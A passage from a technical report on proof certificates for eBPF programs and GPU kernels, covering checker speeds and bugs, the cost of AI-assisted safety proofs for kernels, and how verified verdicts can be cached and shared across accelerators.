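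Sun suggests also using certificates for loops, which BCF does not yet do. The verifier now explores a loop repeatedly until it finds nothing new. Instead, the supplier could list the possible states at the start of each block of code, and the verifier would check each block once to confirm the list. The certificate would be much like a Java stack map, but with ranges of numbers as well as types.

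### How long checking takes in practice

Cai and colleagues timed BCF's checker and Keel inside Linux on a server with a 16-core AMD processor. Both took about 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of certificates. For certificates below about 2 kilobytes, most of this time is spent copying the certificate and setting up the checker, so shrinking these certificates further would save almost no time.

| Certificates | BCF's checker | Keel |
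|---|---|---|
| 98.6% of those checked while loading programs | 12–13 microseconds | 12–13 microseconds |
| the other 1.4%, with a median size of 5.4 kilobytes | 110 microseconds | 55 microseconds |
| separate test certificates of 0.3–0.8 megabytes | about 60 milliseconds | about 10 milliseconds |

The times in the last row come from tests outside the operating-system kernel. The figure for BCF's checker is calculated from Cai and colleagues' statement that Keel was 5.8 times faster.

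At these speeds, 174 certificates take a little over 2 milliseconds. Checking took at most 1.2% of any file's loading time with BCF's checker, and at most 0.44% with Keel. The solver and the verifier took nearly all the rest. For 48 files, the verifier needed more than ten minutes just to reach a rejection. So if loading is too slow, a faster checker will not help much, but moving the solver to the compiler might.

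The 3-second figure is also less worrying because the proofs of several megabytes come from a separate collection of test formulas. The largest certificate for the 361 files in BCF's own evaluation was only 24 kilobytes.

Sun describes checking as a linear scan, but a single step can take a long time if it compares two large terms. BCF's checker needed about 20 nanoseconds per byte for certificates of around 5 kilobytes and up to 360 nanoseconds per byte for the 8.4-megabyte one. The two measurements come from different machines, but hardware probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Cai and colleagues found that, on the ten largest certificates that both BCF's checker and Keel accepted, BCF's checker spent 58% of its time comparing terms piece by piece. Keel avoids this by storing each term once, and it was 6 to 18 times faster on those certificates.

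### Thirteen bugs in a small checker

One person can read a checker of 5,000 lines, but the 13 bugs that Cai and colleagues reported suggest that this isn't enough to make it trustworthy. Ten of the bugs involve the eight rules that make proofs short by having the checker compute something or look up an equation, and only three involve the other 42 rules, which mostly rearrange what earlier steps have established.

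The simplest bug concerns the rule for adding up terms. BCF's checker never did the addition. It accepted whatever equation the certificate contained and logged a warning. In the 800-byte example, it therefore checked the conversions with some care but accepted steps 1 and 2 without checking them, although the whole proof depends on them. The bug left 7.2% of all steps in the 361 evaluation files unchecked.

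Another bug came from an equation that is true in ordinary arithmetic but not on a computer. It states that *y* × *a* is less than *x* × *a* if *y* is less than *x* and *a* is positive, and not otherwise. The checker applied this even when the products were too large for the available bits. For example, take 8-bit numbers with *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2. The product 64 × 2 should be 128, but it wraps around to −128, so *y* × *a* is less than *x* × *a*. The equation gives the opposite result, because 64 is not less than 0.

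A single false equation of this kind is enough to forge a certificate. Cai and colleagues built a forged certificate with 13 steps. The checker first computes that the left side of the equation is true, and the false equation then implies that the right side is true. But the checker also computes that the right side is false, which gives a contradiction. Since this argument never uses the assumption about the program, the same certificate "proves" every program safe. An operating-system kernel with BCF's checker accepted forged certificates, while one with Keel rejected them.

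Sharing terms also caused a bug. To compare two expressions regardless of order, the checker sorted their parts, but in one special case it sorted the stored term itself instead of a copy. This could turn "*z* < *y*" into "*y* < *z*" everywhere in the proof, even in the assumption that the checker had already compared with the formula from the operating-system kernel. Cai and colleagues found this bug by reading the code and did not build a certificate that exploits it.

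Someone could use certain certificates to attack the machine directly. One rule searched through nested expressions and tracked its position in a list with room for 64 entries, but the code allowed up to 128. An expression nested 65 levels deep made it write past the end of the list. Depending on how the operating-system kernel was compiled, this would either halt the machine or let the attacker choose which code ran next.

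Sun had reported that tools for detecting memory errors found none in his tests. His result is consistent with the later findings because his proofs came from a solver designed to produce valid ones, and an attacker has no reason to produce valid proofs. Cai and colleagues generated about 64 million altered certificates and ran both checkers on them. This exposed several of the bugs, including two that they had not found any other way.

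### A checker with its own proof

Keel accepts the same certificate format as BCF's checker. Cai and colleagues first wrote a simple version in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the assumption is impossible. They then wrote a second version that corresponds closely to C, and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the simple version does. A 268-line program, which also has to be correct, translates this second version into C.

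The result is 6,616 lines of C. About 65,000 lines of proof connect it to the simple version and establish limits on the time and memory it uses. AI tools helped write the code and the proofs, and Lean checked the proofs. Keel took less total time than BCF's checker, even though it checks the steps that BCF's checker skipped. Both loaded the same 1,226 of the 1,588 files.

Keel stores the known equations in a table, separate from the code that applies them. To add an equation, a developer has to prove only that it is true. Cai and colleagues added 13 equations with 633 lines of Lean and no changes to the C functions. This separation makes it easier to shorten proofs later without adding mistakes to the checker.

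### Certificates designed to exhaust the machine

BCF has some protection against certificates that only waste the machine's time and memory. It limits the size of a certificate, lets the user interrupt the check, and deletes a conclusion once no later step uses it. Each step may use only earlier steps, which also prevents two steps from proving each other. But as the series of doublings shows, a small certificate can still describe an enormous term.

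Keel therefore gives each certificate a work budget and a memory budget, which both grow linearly with the size of the input. The work budget is about one million units plus 32 for each byte of the certificate and the condition. Before any operation whose length depends on the input, Keel subtracts what the operation will use from the budget, and rejects the certificate if not enough is left. Keel could in principle reject a valid proof this way, but none of the test certificates used much more than a third of either budget. Tracking the budgets slowed the ten largest checks by about 2%.

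Cai and colleagues also proved that no operation can bypass the budgets, which guarantees Keel's linear limits on time and memory. The proven time limit allows about two million times more basic operations per byte than any test certificate needed. It rules out checks that never end or whose time grows exponentially, but it is useless for predicting how long a check will take. The limit also applies to each certificate separately, so a program that needs thousands of certificates can still take thousands of times as long to check unless another limit covers the total.

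### Neither system appears to be in Linux yet

Sun's patch series was still only a request for comments in February 2026, three months after he posted it. Starovoitov had said before asking his question that it was not yet a review. To test Keel, Cai and colleagues had to add BCF's patches to a pre-release version of Linux 6.19, which did not include them. Keel depends on the same connections to the verifier, so those would have to be added to Linux first.

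In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (2026), a talk proposed for a Linux developers' conference in October 2026, Fink says the current verifier both finds and checks its proofs inside the operating-system kernel. The measurements for BCF and Keel therefore come from real eBPF programs running on modified versions of Linux, not yet from everyday use.

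## What do proofs about GPU kernels cost today?

The eBPF certificates are mostly about arithmetic in a single thread, whereas a proof about a GPU kernel must also hold for every order in which its threads might act. In 2026 several groups proved properties of GPU kernels that do real AI work. An attempt to prove memory safety now costs a few dollars in AI use and typically takes ten to twenty-five minutes. None of the projects described here turned its proofs into compact certificates, so they did not directly measure how long an accelerator would need to check one.

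### Seventy-five lines of proof per instruction

Koska and colleagues have the most demanding goal. They prove in Lean that every completed run of a GPU kernel leaves the specified result in memory, which is a much stronger property than staying inside a buffer.

| GPU kernel | PTX instructions | Lines of proof | Lines per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two threads sharing a work counter | 15 | 876 | 58 |
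| Multiply each number by a constant and add another | 18 | 1,077 | 60 |
| Simple matrix multiplication | 42 | 1,923 | 46 |
| FlashAttention (a fast method for the attention step in language models) | 67 | 2,045 | 31 |
| Matrix multiplication for Ampere GPUs | 94 | 5,418 | 58 |
| Matrix multiplication for Hopper GPUs | 98 | 16,973 | 173 |
| Mixture of experts (three launches) | 120 | 5,722 | 48 |
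| Total | 454 | 34,034 | 75 |

In the smallest example, two threads each add 1 to a shared counter and receive its old value. The thread that receives 0 writes to one memory cell, and the thread that receives 1 writes to another. The argument is short in English: one addition must come first, so the threads receive different numbers and each cell has exactly one writer. The Lean proof takes 876 lines because it has to derive from PTX's memory rules that the second addition reads the value written by the first.

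The number of instructions doesn't reliably predict the length of the proof. The Hopper program has four more instructions than the Ampere one, but its proof is three times as long. On Hopper, one hardware unit copies the next pieces of the matrices into shared memory while another multiplies the current pieces. The proof must show that each copy has finished before the multiplication reads it, and that no copy overwrites data still in use. Fast programs for recent GPUs rely heavily on this overlap, so Hopper's 173 lines of proof per instruction is probably a better estimate for them than the average of 75.

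Donaldson (2026), who helped build an earlier verifier for GPU kernels, reports that the verified operating-system kernel seL4 has about 19 lines of proof per line of C, and the verified compiler CompCert has about five per line of compiler code. A PTX instruction usually does less than a line of C, so 75 lines of proof per instruction seems high. Donaldson also cites a study of seL4 and other large projects in which proof length grew with the square of the length of the statement proved. If that holds for GPU kernels too, multiplying 75 by the number of instructions would underestimate the proof length for large kernels.

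The table leaves out about 5,600 lines of general results that the proofs share. It also leaves out the 2,629 lines of definitions that model PTX, which belong to the trusted computing base.

None of this gives the size of a certificate, because Lean expands the lines that people and AI systems write into a more detailed proof before its core checks it. Koska and colleagues don't report the size of the expanded proofs or how long Lean takes to check them. They name four AI models that helped write the proofs but don't say how much time or money the writing took.

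They give no speeds. They wrote the PTX by hand to keep it simple, but compiler output contains optimisations that would make the proofs harder. They also treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so the proofs cannot show whether rounding errors would spoil a training run. This matters little for a rule about memory, because addresses are whole numbers.

The proofs also assume that the program never does anything that PTX leaves undefined, such as reading a number from a misaligned address. This assumption matters more for a memory-safety policy, which would have to establish part of it.

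### A few dollars per attempt at a safety proof

*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) targets a narrower property and tests it on far more programs. The system, built at NVIDIA and Stanford, tries to prove that a GPU kernel makes no invalid memory accesses and that its threads don't interfere with each other, but not that its results are correct.

An AI model first annotates the source code with what must be true at launch, what stays true in each loop, and which thread may use which part of memory. A verifier called VerCors turns the program and its annotations into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver, which searches for values that would make a formula true. To prove that P implies C, the solver checks that no values make P true and C false. If the proof fails, the AI revises the annotations and tries again, up to 12 times. A separate test deletes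 the annotations and compares what is left with the original byte for byte, to confirm that the AI changed nothing else.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested 740 instances containing 1,370 GPU kernels. An instance is one implementation of a task, often with several GPU kernels.

| Collection | Instances | Proved safe | Potential bug | No answer | Average time per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
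| SOL-ExecBench | 64 | 11 | 39 | 14 | 11 minutes |
| Optimised CUDA programs | 28 | 25 | 3 | 0 | not given |
| KernelBench | 648 | 48 | 540 | 60 | 24 minutes |
| Total | 740 | 84 (11.4%) | 582 (78.6%) | 74 (10%) | |

The low success rate seems to come mostly from the programs. The system proved 25 of the 28 optimised CUDA programs safe and, in a separate test, 89 of 100 older, simpler GPU kernels. More than half of the potential bugs are integer overflows, many of which occur only with enormous inputs. One program multiplies the batch number by the number of channels in 32-bit arithmetic, which overflows if these are 65,536 and 32,768. A launch precondition that limits the sizes would probably make many such programs provable, and checking it would take a few comparisons per launch.

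AI use cost an average of $3.58 per instance, or $2.26 and about 183,000 tokens per GPU kernel. Failed attempts also cost money, so if the average applies to all 740 instances, the total was about $2,650, or $32 for each instance proved safe. That total also paid for 582 bug reports. It doesn't include the cost of the 16-core server that ran the verifier. Running the verifier took slightly more than half of the total time.

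Some of this work carries over from one program to the next. KernelArmor keeps a handbook of annotation patterns that have worked before. In a test on six cases, it proved two safe both with and without the handbook. In those two cases, the handbook cut the rounds from 12 to 6 and from 8 to 7. Six cases are too few to tell how many rounds it would save in general.

The proofs rely on launch preconditions about the sizes of arrays, their alignment, and which parts of memory the program may use. Most of these are quick to check, but some are not. One AI-optimised program in the study copies entries from a cache and then clears them. If its list of cache positions contains the same position twice, one group of threads may clear an entry before another has read it. Ruling this out in advance would require checking the whole list for duplicates at every launch.

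### How much speed the proofs cost

Chatterjee and colleagues also measured whether a program has to be slower to be provable. They had an AI agent write and optimise GPU kernels for 11 tasks, with seven runs per task. In one version, the agent kept its fastest program that gave correct results. In the other, each new best program also had to pass KernelArmor. All 77 runs of the second version ended with a verified program, and these programs kept 99% of the speedup on average. The largest loss in a task's median speedup was about 7%.

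Without the requirement, only 12 of the 77 final programs passed. Most of the agent's repairs were minor, such as using 64-bit arithmetic for sizes, adding a slower path for misaligned data, or testing once at the start whether the input and output overlapped.

The search took longer. The median KernelArmor run took 12 minutes, and half of the optimisation runs spent at least 1.45 hours in KernelArmor. In 13 of the 77 runs, the system rejected a program that was more than 1% faster than the final one. Seven of those rejections happened because it could neither prove the program safe nor find a bug.

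The 99% figure has two limitations. First, the experiment used an A40, an Ampere GPU without the Hopper hardware that made Koska and colleagues' longest proof so long. Second, the verified programs for the two matrix-multiplication tasks ran about 21 times as fast as the PyTorch reference, but they left the multiplication to NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. KernelArmor checks that a program calls the library properly, but assumes that the library itself is correct. An accelerator that ran only certified code would need certificates for the library as well.

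### Running a solver again is not checking a certificate

A supplier could send a program with KernelArmor's annotations, and the receiving machine could rerun the verifier without repeating the AI's work. Dividing the average verification time by the average number of rounds gives roughly 100 seconds per round for SOL-ExecBench and 140 for KernelBench. Keel, by comparison, needs a couple of milliseconds for all the certificates of an average eBPF file.

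The annotations supply the loop invariants, though, and the solver still has to search for a proof of every formula, whereas a certificate already contains the proofs. A hostile supplier could also send annotations that keep the solver busy, and a time limit on the search would make the machine reject some safe programs.

Even honest suppliers would have trouble predicting the outcome. Donaldson explains that renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a proof fail or time out, although neither changes the meaning. In his GPUVerify project, switching solvers could change the running time dramatically, and simplifying a program sometimes made it much slower to verify. Engineers at Amazon reported that such problems delayed deployments of a verified authorisation system. If the solver ran at load time, updating it could block a program that had previously loaded.

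Rerunning the verifier would also add VerCors, Z3 and the software between them to the trusted computing base. BCF avoids this for eBPF by having its solver write out a proof, but Chatterjee and colleagues don't report doing the same for GPU kernels.

### Automatic checks for fixed sizes

Two other tools need neither AI nor annotations, because they check a GPU kernel only for particular sizes. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes Volta, which tests whether an optimised GPU kernel computes the same function as a simple one. Volta runs both kernels with symbols in place of the input numbers and obtains a formula for each output. During the run, it also checks for data races, in which one thread writes to a memory cell that another is using without proper synchronisation. If there are none, a theorem guarantees that every thread order gives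 the same formulas. Volta then compares the two kernels' formulas.

| Optimised GPU kernel | Running both programs on symbols | Comparing the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up 128 numbers | 2–4 milliseconds | less than 1 millisecond |
| AI-written convolution | 32 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication, human-written | 30–45 seconds | 89–94 seconds |
| FlashAttention, three versions | 4–8 seconds | about 154 seconds |

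These times depend on how much work the program does, because Volta follows every pass through a loop. Doubling the number of passes roughly doubles the time needed to run the program on symbols. The proof for the array loop, by contrast, was the same few lines for any *n*. To limit the work, Volta compares only one thread block, a group of threads that cooperate on one part of the output, and assumes that the others behave the same way. It can't handle the asynchronous copies that many programs for recent GPUs use.

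Volta's comparison method is built for this kind of formula, and a general solver would not always work in its place. Driscoll and colleagues gave Z3 the formula for a single output of each program. It solved the matrix multiplications quickly but stopped without an answer on the three FlashAttention versions after 3 seconds. When they added the rule that *e*^*x* times *e*^*y* equals *e*^(*x* + *y*), Z3 ran for more than five minutes and still found no answer. Volta took about 6.4 seconds for the same formula.

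*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) adds support for asynchronous copies and calculations. The tool simulates the program once and records which operations must wait for which others. It then proves that the same waiting rules apply in every possible order, so it doesn't have to check each one. It verified 105 of 189 combinations of a GPU kernel and fixed sizes, taken from 12 widely used libraries and compilers, with a median time of 14.9 seconds. It flagged 64 for potential errors, some of which developers have since confirmed and fixed.

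SentryWard saves a lot of time by using a single description for all threads that do the same thing. For matrix multiplication, making the output eight times as large changed the checking time by less than 10%. Checking time still grows roughly in proportion to the length of the sums.

A result from either tool applies only to the sizes checked. The launch precondition is therefore very strict, but the host can test it easily by comparing the actual sizes with the verified ones. A service that handles inputs of many lengths could need many separate checks.

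A proof can also make a program faster. Wu and colleagues tried deleting synchronisation steps from 95 GPU kernels, keeping a deletion only if SentryWard still found no race or other memory error. They removed steps from 83 kernels. Running time fell by a median of only 1%, and by 15% in the best case. But SentryWard assumes that a write becomes visible to all threads as soon as it happens, which real GPUs don't guarantee, so a deletion that passes its checks might not be safe on the chip.

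### The gap between PTX and machine code

None of these results covers the code that the chip runs. Volta, SentryWard and the Lean proofs work on PTX, which NVIDIA's translator still has to turn into machine code. KernelArmor works one step earlier, on CUDA source code.

Trusting the translator is a risk. Donaldson and his colleagues tested GPU compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, another language for GPU kernels. In later tests of graphics compilers, they found bugs affecting every combination of GPU and driver they tried. These results are several years old and don't cover NVIDIA's current PTX translator. Still, a hostile supplier can choose a program that triggers a particular bug, so even a rare bug could be enough for an attack.

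Even a translator without bugs can also introduce behavior that a proof doesn't cover, as an example from Koska and colleagues shows. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 0. Thread A reads *x*, does something undefined if it finds 1, and then writes 1 to *y*. Thread B copies *y* to *x*. If both threads run in their written order, A never reaches the undefined step, because it reads *x* before writing the 1 that B could copy there. But the translator may move A's write ahead of its read, and B can then copy the 1 into *x* before A reads it. A proof that assumes the PTX runs in its written order would not cover this case.

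The mismatch can also make a check too strict. SentryWard found an example program in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's collection of matrix routines, that could release a block of memory before a read from it had finished. Wu and colleagues added the missing wait, but the machine code stayed the same because the translator in CUDA 13.2 already inserts it. A checker for PTX would reject the original program, even though its machine code is safe with that version of the translator.

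Proofs about machine code would avoid both problems, since the translator has already made its choices. According to Koska and colleagues, the hardware also issues these instructions in order, which would make undefined steps easier to rule out. But NVIDIA doesn't fully document its machine code, so outsiders can't be sure a model of it is accurate. The chip's manufacturer is in a much better position to build a checker for machine code. Without one, the accelerator's owner has to check PTX and then run a trusted translator, as Linux does with eBPF.

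### Which figures could carry over to an accelerator

To certify a kernel for load-time checking, the supplier would still need annotations and a solver, so today's figure of a few dollars and some minutes per attempt at a safety proof is a fair starting estimate. Writing out a certificate would add to this, and proofs about machine code might take considerably more time and money.

The 99% speed figure should carry over too, at least for similar GPU kernels, because a check at load time adds nothing to the running time. The launch preconditions would also stay much the same whatever the certificate's format.

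The host could run Volta or SentryWard itself when loading a program. For programs the tool can handle, the times above suggest this would usually take from seconds to a few minutes for each GPU kernel and set of sizes. The host would need no certificate but would have to trust the whole tool.

The missing figures are the size of a compact certificate for a GPU kernel and the time a small checker would take to check it. Line counts in Lean and solver search times don't give either figure. Keel's speed is encouraging, but its typical certificates are short and concern a single thread. Still, even Sun's largest test proof took only seconds to check, so checking may well be fast for GPU kernels too. Someone could find out by having a solver output its proofs for the programs that KernelArmor has already verified, then timing a small checker on them.

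## When can the result of an earlier check be reused?

The result of a check stays valid until something it depends on changes. A long training job may restart many times and load the same GPU kernels on thousands of accelerators, so a system that checked every certificate at every start would mostly repeat work. Instead, the host can store each verdict in a cache and look it up the next time it loads the same program:

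```
key := hash(machine code, safety policy, checker version, chip)
if the cache has no entry for key:
    compute the verification condition
    if the certificate does not prove it, refuse to load the program
    cache[key] := the launch preconditions that the proof assumes
load the program
before each launch, test the preconditions in cache[key]
```

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, often 32 bytes long. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly construct two different programs that give the same number, so a matching hash means the host has already checked exactly these bytes. The host needs the certificate only when it finds no match.

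The lookup also takes time, because the host has to hash the whole program. Zavaritsky (2021), in *How to deserialise a WASM module with public V8 apis*, considers using a cryptographic hash as the key for a cache of compiled programs, but objects that hashing is slow. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 100-kilobyte program takes 100 microseconds. Keel checks a typical eBPF certificate in about 12 microseconds, so a cache that skipped only the certificate check could make loading slower. A cache helps much more if a stored verdict also lets the host skip the analysis that produces the verification condition.

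### What the cache key must contain

If the key leaves out something the verdict depends on, the host may accept an unsafe program.

| Left out | How an unsafe program gets in |
|---|---|
| Machine code | The cache identifies programs by file name. A supplier sends a safe program, then a different one under the same name. |
| Compile-time constants | The cache identifies a GPU kernel by its source code. The host checked a version that writes 128 numbers into a buffer for 128. Someone compiles the same source with the constant 256, and it writes past the end. |
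| Policy version | The host cuts a program's buffer from 800 bytes to 400. A program that writes up to byte 800 still loads because of its old verdict. |
| Checker version | An old checker accepted a forged certificate. The new checker would reject it but never runs, because the cache already has a verdict. |
| Target chip | The proof relies on 64 threads executing each instruction together. On a chip that runs them in groups of 32, one group may overwrite data before the other has read it. |
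| Launch preconditions | The cache records only "safe", so the host doesn't test the array loop's precondition at launch. Someone passes too large an *n*, and the loop reads past the end of the array. |

A hash of the final machine code covers the compile-time constants, because the compiler has built them into the instructions. If the host hashes PTX but the proof is about machine code, the key must also include the translator's version, since a new version may produce different instructions.

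It is best to store the launch preconditions as part of the result, as in the procedure above. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a system for AMD GPUs, checks each GPU kernel at load time, stores the preconditions with the result, and compares them with the actual arguments at every launch. For a matrix multiplication, the launch check requires 41 comparisons and takes about 0.04 microseconds. Ensuring that programs launch only checked kernels adds about 8 microseconds per launch, because every request goes through a separate security monitor. Finding the right stored entry can take less time than that. *Guardian* (2024), a system that lets several programs share a GPU safely, spends 557 processor cycles on it, compared with about 9,000 for the launch itself.

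The host must include the certificate in the cache key for a rejection, but not for an acceptance. One valid proof is enough to show that a program is safe, so an acceptance holds whatever certificate comes with the program next time. A rejection shows only that one certificate failed. If the host stored it under the program's hash alone, an attacker could submit someone else's program with an invalid certificate and block that program for everyone.

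Putting too much in the key is safe but wastes time. Developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, found that one of their optimisations made cache keys change from run to run, so the software kept recompiling code it already had. A key can leave out anything that doesn't affect the result. PyTorch's *Engine Caching* describes a cache for compiled parts of neural networks whose key leaves out the network's learned weights. The key for a memory-safety verdict can usually leave them out too. But if a compiler builds some of the weights into the instructions, those weights become part of the machine code and the hash has to cover them.

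The cache also needs protection. Anyone who can add an entry can get a program accepted without a certificate, so the cache is part of the trusted computing base. Deleting an entry does little harm, because the host checks the program again.

### Stored results in phones, Java and browsers

Android has long stored the results of checking apps. A design note for Android's original virtual machine calls bytecode verification "necessary, but slow" and recommends doing as much of it as possible before the app runs. Android now keeps the results in a VDEX file. A developer can supply this file with an app, and in some cases Android then does no further verification during installation.

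An app depends on system libraries, which change with every system update, so a simple cache of results would lose all its entries at each update. Android avoids this by recording the outside facts that each result depended on. These include which class a name referred to and whether one type could stand in for another, according to a copy of the source code that Unplugged publishes. After an update, the system can test these facts against the new libraries without analysing the whole app again. According to Android's documentation, most installed apps still have usable VDEX files after an update, even though the libraries they depend on have probably changed. If a supplied VDEX file is damaged, Android ignores it and does not use the fast method.

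Java's older class-data sharing feature stores classes in a form that the virtual machine can load quickly. *JEP 483* (Lam, Heidinga and Rose, 2023) extends this to classes that the virtual machine has already loaded and linked, which includes checking their bytecode. The developer runs the program once to record which classes it uses, builds a cache from the recording, and uses the cache in later runs. Inside Java's *Run Into the New Year with Java's Ahead-of-Time Cache Optimizations* (2026) describes the same three steps in current versions.

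OpenJDK's *JEP draft* for this feature reports that a short program using almost 600 library classes ran in 0.018 seconds instead of 0.031. A larger web application started in 2.604 seconds instead of 4.486. Both times fell by 42%. The cache for the short program took up 11.4 megabytes. Much of the saving comes from not having to read and parse the classes again, so skipping verification alone would save less.

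The savings are larger for WebAssembly, a compact program format that browsers translate into machine code. V8's *Code caching for WebAssembly developers* says that Chrome's optimising compiler can take 30 seconds to a minute or more on a large program. Chrome stores the machine code so that it can skip this step next time. But because it stores the code and not just the result of the check, most of the time saved is compilation time.

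Chrome also caches code from different websites separately, even if the code is identical. With a shared cache, a site could infer from a program's load time whether the user had visited another site that uses it. The same could happen on a cluster with several customers, because if a GPU kernel loads unusually fast, another customer has probably used it before. Separate caches would prevent this, but the host would then have to check popular GPU kernels once per customer.

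Loading a stored result can also crash a program before the result is used. Tekman (2024), in *Consuming code cache from older V8 version*, reports that this sometimes happened with a cache written by an older version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The host should therefore compare version numbers before it reads anything else in an entry.

### How many GPU kernels a training job loads

Mai and colleagues give one of the few counts of GPU kernels in a real training job, in which they fine-tuned a small language model with 124 million weights on one GPU. The job used 73 kernels (67 by another count in the same paper), and checking all of them took 162 milliseconds. Their system, Honeycomb, uses no certificates. Its validator, about 12,300 lines long, works out the range of every address directly from AMD machine code. It handles regular access patterns well, but the developer has to add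 a run-time check if a program uses one array to look up positions in another. Checking time grew roughly in proportion to the number of instructions, and no kernel took much more than 30 milliseconds.

Large models launch GPU kernels far more often. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) counted 206,503 launches in one profiled step of DeepSeek-V4 post-training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The step probably used far fewer distinct kernels, because a model repeats similar layers many times. If it used 1,000, each would run about 200 times on average. At Honeycomb's speed, testing the launch preconditions for the whole step would take about 8 milliseconds, while the step had almost 40 seconds of computation.

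The libraries give an upper range. NVIDIA says that large ones such as cuDNN and cuBLAS contain tens of thousands of GPU kernels, of which a typical application uses perhaps 5%, or 1,000 out of every 20,000. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, similarly found that the machine-learning jobs they tested didn't need about 75% of the GPU code in the frameworks' libraries. Some of the unneeded code is for other kinds of GPU. Checking everything in the libraries would take several times as long as checking only what the job uses.

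In CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPUs, the call to the function `cuModuleGetFunction` is a convenient place for the check. Software must make this call before the processor can launch a GPU kernel, and Zhang and Ali-Eldin found that it happens only once per GPU kernel, however often the kernel runs afterwards. According to NVIDIA's *Lazy Loading*, CUDA has by default waited for this call before loading the GPU kernel into memory on all platforms since version 12.3.

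A check at `cuModuleGetFunction` misses a few GPU kernels. Some have to load earlier, together with the rest of their file. A GPU kernel can also launch another one without involving the CPU, and these launches don't go through `cuModuleGetFunction`. Both kernels are in the same binary file, so the host can cover these launches by checking all the GPU kernels in that file. Loading on first use may also delay a rejection until hours into a job, for example when the job first runs an evaluation. The operator can prevent this by having the host check everything the job needs before the job starts.

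### How compilers keep producing new GPU kernels

Many GPU kernels are generated from a model's code rather than taken from a fixed library. PyTorch's `torch.compile` generates them from Python code, largely through Triton, a language and compiler for GPU kernels. Both tools cache their results. According to PyTorch's *Compile Time Caching Configuration*, a new process can reuse a compiled part of the model if the computation, the shapes of the input arrays and the settings are the same.

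A new input shape can therefore lead to a new binary, to which the old verdict doesn't apply. PyTorch's developers found that new shapes caused many recompilations. They reduced the number by marking some sizes as variable, so that one binary handles a range of sizes. This would also reduce the number of certificates, but each proof would have to hold for every size in the range.

Libraries can also switch to a different GPU kernel when the size changes. In Mai and colleagues' tests, AMD's matrix library used several versions of a kernel, depending on the size of the matrices. Switching doesn't create new binaries, but the host may need verdicts for versions the job hasn't used before.

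Automatic tuning produces many more binaries. The compiler builds several versions of a GPU kernel, times each one on the GPU, and keeps the fastest. Each version must run to be timed, so an accelerator that accepts only certified programs would need a certificate even for the versions the compiler discards. One alternative is to tune on a separate machine that holds no sensitive data and doesn't require certificates. Only the fastest versions would then need certificates.

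This makes a big difference when AI systems write the GPU kernels. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) draws on an archive of 12,388 different GPU kernels written by language models, with 618 GPU-hours of timing measurements, or about three minutes per kernel. At KernelArmor's average of $2.26 per kernel, trying to prove all of them safe would cost about $28,000, but proving only the few that someone will use would cost very little.

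Compilation already takes so long that the time to check the result may hardly matter. PyTorch's developers report that they cut compilation for one of Meta's largest models from around 3,000 seconds to just under 500. They also introduced Mega-Cache, an archive of compiled code and tuning results that jobs can download and share. Certificates could go into the same archive. The receiving machine should still hash the code it downloads, because someone may have altered the archive. The same applies to the cache where NVIDIA's driver stores machine code translated from PTX. If an attacker changed that machine code, an earlier check of the PTX would offer no protection.

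### Sharing verdicts between machines

A host could accept another machine's signed verdict on a program instead of checking the program itself. In *Techniques for Trusted Software Engineering*, Devanbu, Fong and Stubblebine (1998) proposed this for proof-carrying code. They put the checker in a tamper-resistant device at the supplier's site. The device checks the proof and signs the program together with its verification condition. The host only has to check the signature and confirm that the condition covers its own safety policy.

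Reusing a result saves more time when the check is slower. Suppose a job loads 1,000 GPU kernels on each of 10,000 accelerators. At Honeycomb's average of 2.2 milliseconds per kernel, checking the kernels for one accelerator takes 2.2 seconds. At SentryWard's median of 14.9 seconds, it takes about 4.1 hours. The table assumes that all caches are empty and that each checker handles one GPU kernel at a time.

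| Who checks | Fast check | Slow check | What the chips must also trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip | 2.2 seconds of waiting, 6 hours of computation in total | 4.1 hours of waiting, 41,000 hours of computation in total | nothing |
| One machine per cluster | 2.2 seconds of waiting and of computation | 4.1 hours of waiting and of computation | that machine and its signing key |
| A central service | almost no waiting if another cluster has already submitted the GPU kernels | the same | the service, its signing key and whoever controls it |

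Each chip also has to check signatures, but one signature can cover a list of all 1,000 hashes, so this takes very little time.

With a fast check, signed verdicts save each chip about two seconds the first time it loads the job, and almost nothing after that because the chip has its own cache. That saving seems too small to justify trusting another machine. Sharing verdicts is close to essential when the check is slow. A cluster could spread the work over 100 machines and finish in about two and a half minutes, but the chips would have to trust all 100.

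Whom the safety policy is meant to restrain also matters. If a company wants to protect its own cluster from faulty or malicious GPU kernels, it can reasonably trust a checking machine that it runs itself. If a government or a treaty partner wants to restrain the company, that machine can hold the signing key only if the company can't tamper with the machine. Devanbu and colleagues suggest keeping the checking device permanently connected and asking it for a signed reply at random times. If it fails to reply, the other machines stop accepting its key. This makes it harder to take the device away and open it, but they acknowledge that people have broken into such devices.

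A central service removes the need for a device in every cluster, but a stolen key would affect every chip that relies on the service. Companies would also have to send it their GPU kernels, which may contain trade secrets. With a device at the supplier's site, by contrast, neither the proof nor the annotations leave the building. Devanbu and colleagues had not finished their implementation and gave no timings.

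### Withdrawing verdicts after a checker bug

Someone will eventually find a bug in a checker, as Cai and colleagues found in BCF's checker. If each chip does its own checking, they all need an update. With signed verdicts, only the machines that sign need a new checker, but the chips must stop accepting verdicts from the old one.

Devanbu and colleagues handle this with short-lived statements. A configuration manager regularly signs a dated statement that a certain checker version is still good, and each host accepts a verdict only if it has a recent statement for that version. When someone finds a bug in a version, the manager stops issuing statements for it. Hosts then reject that version's verdicts once their last statement is too old, so they don't depend on a warning that an attacker could block.

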